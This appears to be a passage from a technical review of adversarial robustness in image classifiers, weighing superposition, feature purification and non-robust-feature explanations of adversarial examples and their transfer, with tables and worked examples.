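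The CIFAR-10 robustness results leave the same gap. The attacks below could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, and the corrupted images have blur, noise, weather effects and similar alterations.

| Dimensions | Average overlap between class vectors | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
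| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to argue that low capacity does not cause the vulnerability, because accuracy on corrupted images follows ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack does not. But the table is also evidence against explaining the vulnerability by overlapping class vectors. Moving from two dimensions to ten reduces the overlap by four fifths, yet accuracy under attack hardly changes. Among images that the network classified correctly before the attack, the share misclassified under attack rises slightly, from about 80% to 85%.

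Giving every class its own dimension removed the vulnerability in the synthetic task but not in the vision transformer, so overlap in the final layer can't be the main reason that network is vulnerable. Overlap between features in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

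They also found that vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts arranged the classes similarly, such as placing "cat" close to "dog", as a shared fault would require. But when they fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10, the classes ended up equally spaced and in a different order each time. They attribute this to the near-perfect accuracy of the fine-tuned networks, which seldom confused any two classes. The transfer rates of 5% to 98% all come from the synthetic task, so it is unclear how much these arrangements affect transfer between image classifiers.

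Superposition can also increase without a deliberately narrow layer. When the researchers raised weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions accounting for 95% of the variance in a network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and class overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay can remove the fragility that comes from unused random weights, but it may also push internal features closer together.

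### Superposition and adversarial training in toy models

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a bolder proposal, that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Superposition was measured as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights in W divided by the number of hidden units. The weight vector of a stored feature has a length of about 1, so the sum roughly counts the stored features. The same matrix both compresses and reconstructs, so one layer cannot shrink its weights while the next enlarges its own, which would make the measure mean little.

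Shi and colleagues varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each input feature was present. Rarer features interfere less often, so a network can store more of them. The researchers then looked for perturbations a tenth as long as the average input that increased the reconstruction error. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Shi and colleagues note that Elhage and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2022, with vulnerability more than tripling as superposition formed.

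Vulnerability dropped temporarily when networks stored features in pairs of opposite directions, so how features are arranged matters as well as how many there are. The networks have no classes, so vulnerability here means a poor reconstruction rather than a wrong label. A network that stores more features also gives an attacker more of them to alter, which would also fit the view that adversarial examples are features.

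Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension, even when they kept the data the same. In one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. But some adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their remaining superposition.

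*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated this experiment and found that adversarially trained networks stored fewer features. A second version used 30 strong features, scaled by 6, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels. The ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

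Elimadi treats the weak features as the non-robust features of the 2019 paper. This follows almost automatically from the set-up. A rough calculation puts the length of the attack at about 1, while no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so an attack could easily overwhelm any of them. A weak feature also contributed only about 1/900 as much to the squared loss as a strong one, so a network could drop it with little increase in loss.

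Even so, the result suggests another interpretation of Gorton and Lewis's experiment. Adversarial training might make networks robust by removing non-robust features, and reduce superposition as a side effect. In that case, the drop in superposition would not show that interference caused the original vulnerability.

### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet18

Nobody knows the full list of internal features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis estimated superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large learned list. More superposition should make this approximation worse. They compared an ordinary ResNet18 with three adversarially trained ones. For the same number of active directions, the approximation was better in the more robust networks.

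They could think of no other change in the network that would have this effect, but one possibility is that adversarially trained networks ignore much of the fine detail in a picture. Their activations might then vary in fewer ways and be easier to approximate, even if the remaining internal features overlapped just as much.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many directions were active for ordinary and attacked images. In the last of the four stages, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8. In the earlier layers, it raised the count by factors of 1.1 to 1.4. Their original figure exaggerated the differences because of a plotting bug, which they corrected in September 2025. The counts here match the corrected version.

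The increase under PGD fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features. But a single-step gradient attack raised the last-stage count only to 128, so it either rarely fooled the network or worked without activating many extra features. The counts also weren't compared with those for random noise of the same size, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might activate more directions for any unusual input. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes.

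### Fragile weights without overlapping features

Separately trained networks can also share a fault when the features they have to learn do not overlap at all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, modelled an image as x = Mz + ξ. The d columns of M are patterns at right angles to one another, about k entries of z are non-zero, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of $\langle w^{\star}, z\rangle$, a weighted sum in which every pattern counts about equally. They proved that ordinary gradient descent gives many hidden units in a two-layer network weights of roughly this form:

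$$w_i \approx M_j + \Theta\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\sum_{j'\neq j} w^{\star}_{j'}M_{j'}$$

The first term detects a single pattern. The second is a "dense mixture" that contains a trace of every other pattern, each with a weight proportional to k/d.

With d = 10,000 and k = 28, and ignoring constants, an ordinary image of length 1 contains only 28 patterns, and the mixture's response to it is about 0.003. A perturbation of length 1 spread over all 10,000 patterns, with matching signs, produces a response of 0.28, a hundred times larger. The mixture therefore barely affects ordinary accuracy, and removing it would do little to reduce the ordinary training loss.

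Adversarial training removes it while changing only a small part of each weight vector, a process Allen-Zhu and Li call feature purification. In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the weights after adversarial training stayed close to those from ordinary training. For ResNet-34, this change raised accuracy under attack from 0% to more than 42%.

The theorem holds even with unlimited training data and weight decay, so overfitting and unused random weights are not needed to explain the result. The mixture arises because each step of gradient descent favours the direction $Mw^{\star}$, which agrees with the label on average. That direction does not depend on the random starting weights, so a single perturbation can fool independently trained networks.

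The theory attributes the fragility to the learned weights, since a robust network could fit the same data. But the attack direction $Mw^{\star}$ also correlates with the label, and predicts it perfectly when there is no noise. Under the 2019 definition, it is a useful, non-robust feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li say that their theorem supports the account by Ilyas and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li's example shows how training can build a shared weakness into networks, but the perturbation that exploits it is still a feature of the data.

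### Whether transfer identifies a data feature

Interference offers a different explanation of transfer. Networks trained on similar data may arrange their internal features in similar ways, so the same combination of small changes would fool all of them. The data still matter because they determine which concepts occur together. But the perturbation need not contain any pattern typical of the wrong class, so transfer does not prove that it contains one. Such an attack could also get a high ensemble score, and it might transfer only within one learning paradigm.

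In the four-class example, such an attack starts again from (1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5), raises the evidence for class 3 by 0.41 and lowers the evidence for class 4 by the same amount. The input becomes (1, 0.4, 0.71, 0.09) and the activations become (0.29, 0.31), so the network answers class 2, even though the evidence for classes 1 and 2 has not changed. Every network with the same arrangement makes this mistake, but a new network trained on such inputs labelled "class 2" would probably learn little that helps it recognise class 2.

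This perturbation changes data features (the evidence for classes 3 and 4), but the network wrongly treats them as evidence about classes 1 and 2. Under a strict definition, in which a bug alters no data feature, the example would not count as a bug, even though the wrong answer comes entirely from how the network stores the classes.

The attack is also less efficient than the earlier one, with an L2 length of 0.58 instead of 0.42. When class vectors have equal lengths and the network stores evidence along them, the best attack always adds some evidence for the target class. An ordinary attack may therefore combine interference with real features of that class.

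Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation for why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial examples. They suggest that attacks contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", where a circuit is a group of connected units that computes something. A new network could learn those useful parts even though the old one had combined them wrongly. They did not test this interpretation. Neither superposition paper reports training a network on relabelled attacks, which would be needed to find out how much useful signal the attacks contain.

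Transfer is only part of the case for features, and the best argument is still the relabelled-training result. Nakkiran also had to add a special term to his attack to produce bugs, which suggests that ordinary attacks of that size do use features.

Another objection is that at least one comparison found deep, narrow networks less fragile than shallow, wide ones of the same size. If narrower layers have more superposition, the deep networks should be more fragile. But this prediction assumes that a narrow layer has to store as many features as a wide one, and a deep network could spread its features over more layers.

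Stevinson and colleagues say their account complements the one based on non-robust features. In their view, whether a feature is robust depends on how the network represents it. The same feature could be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it interferes with them.
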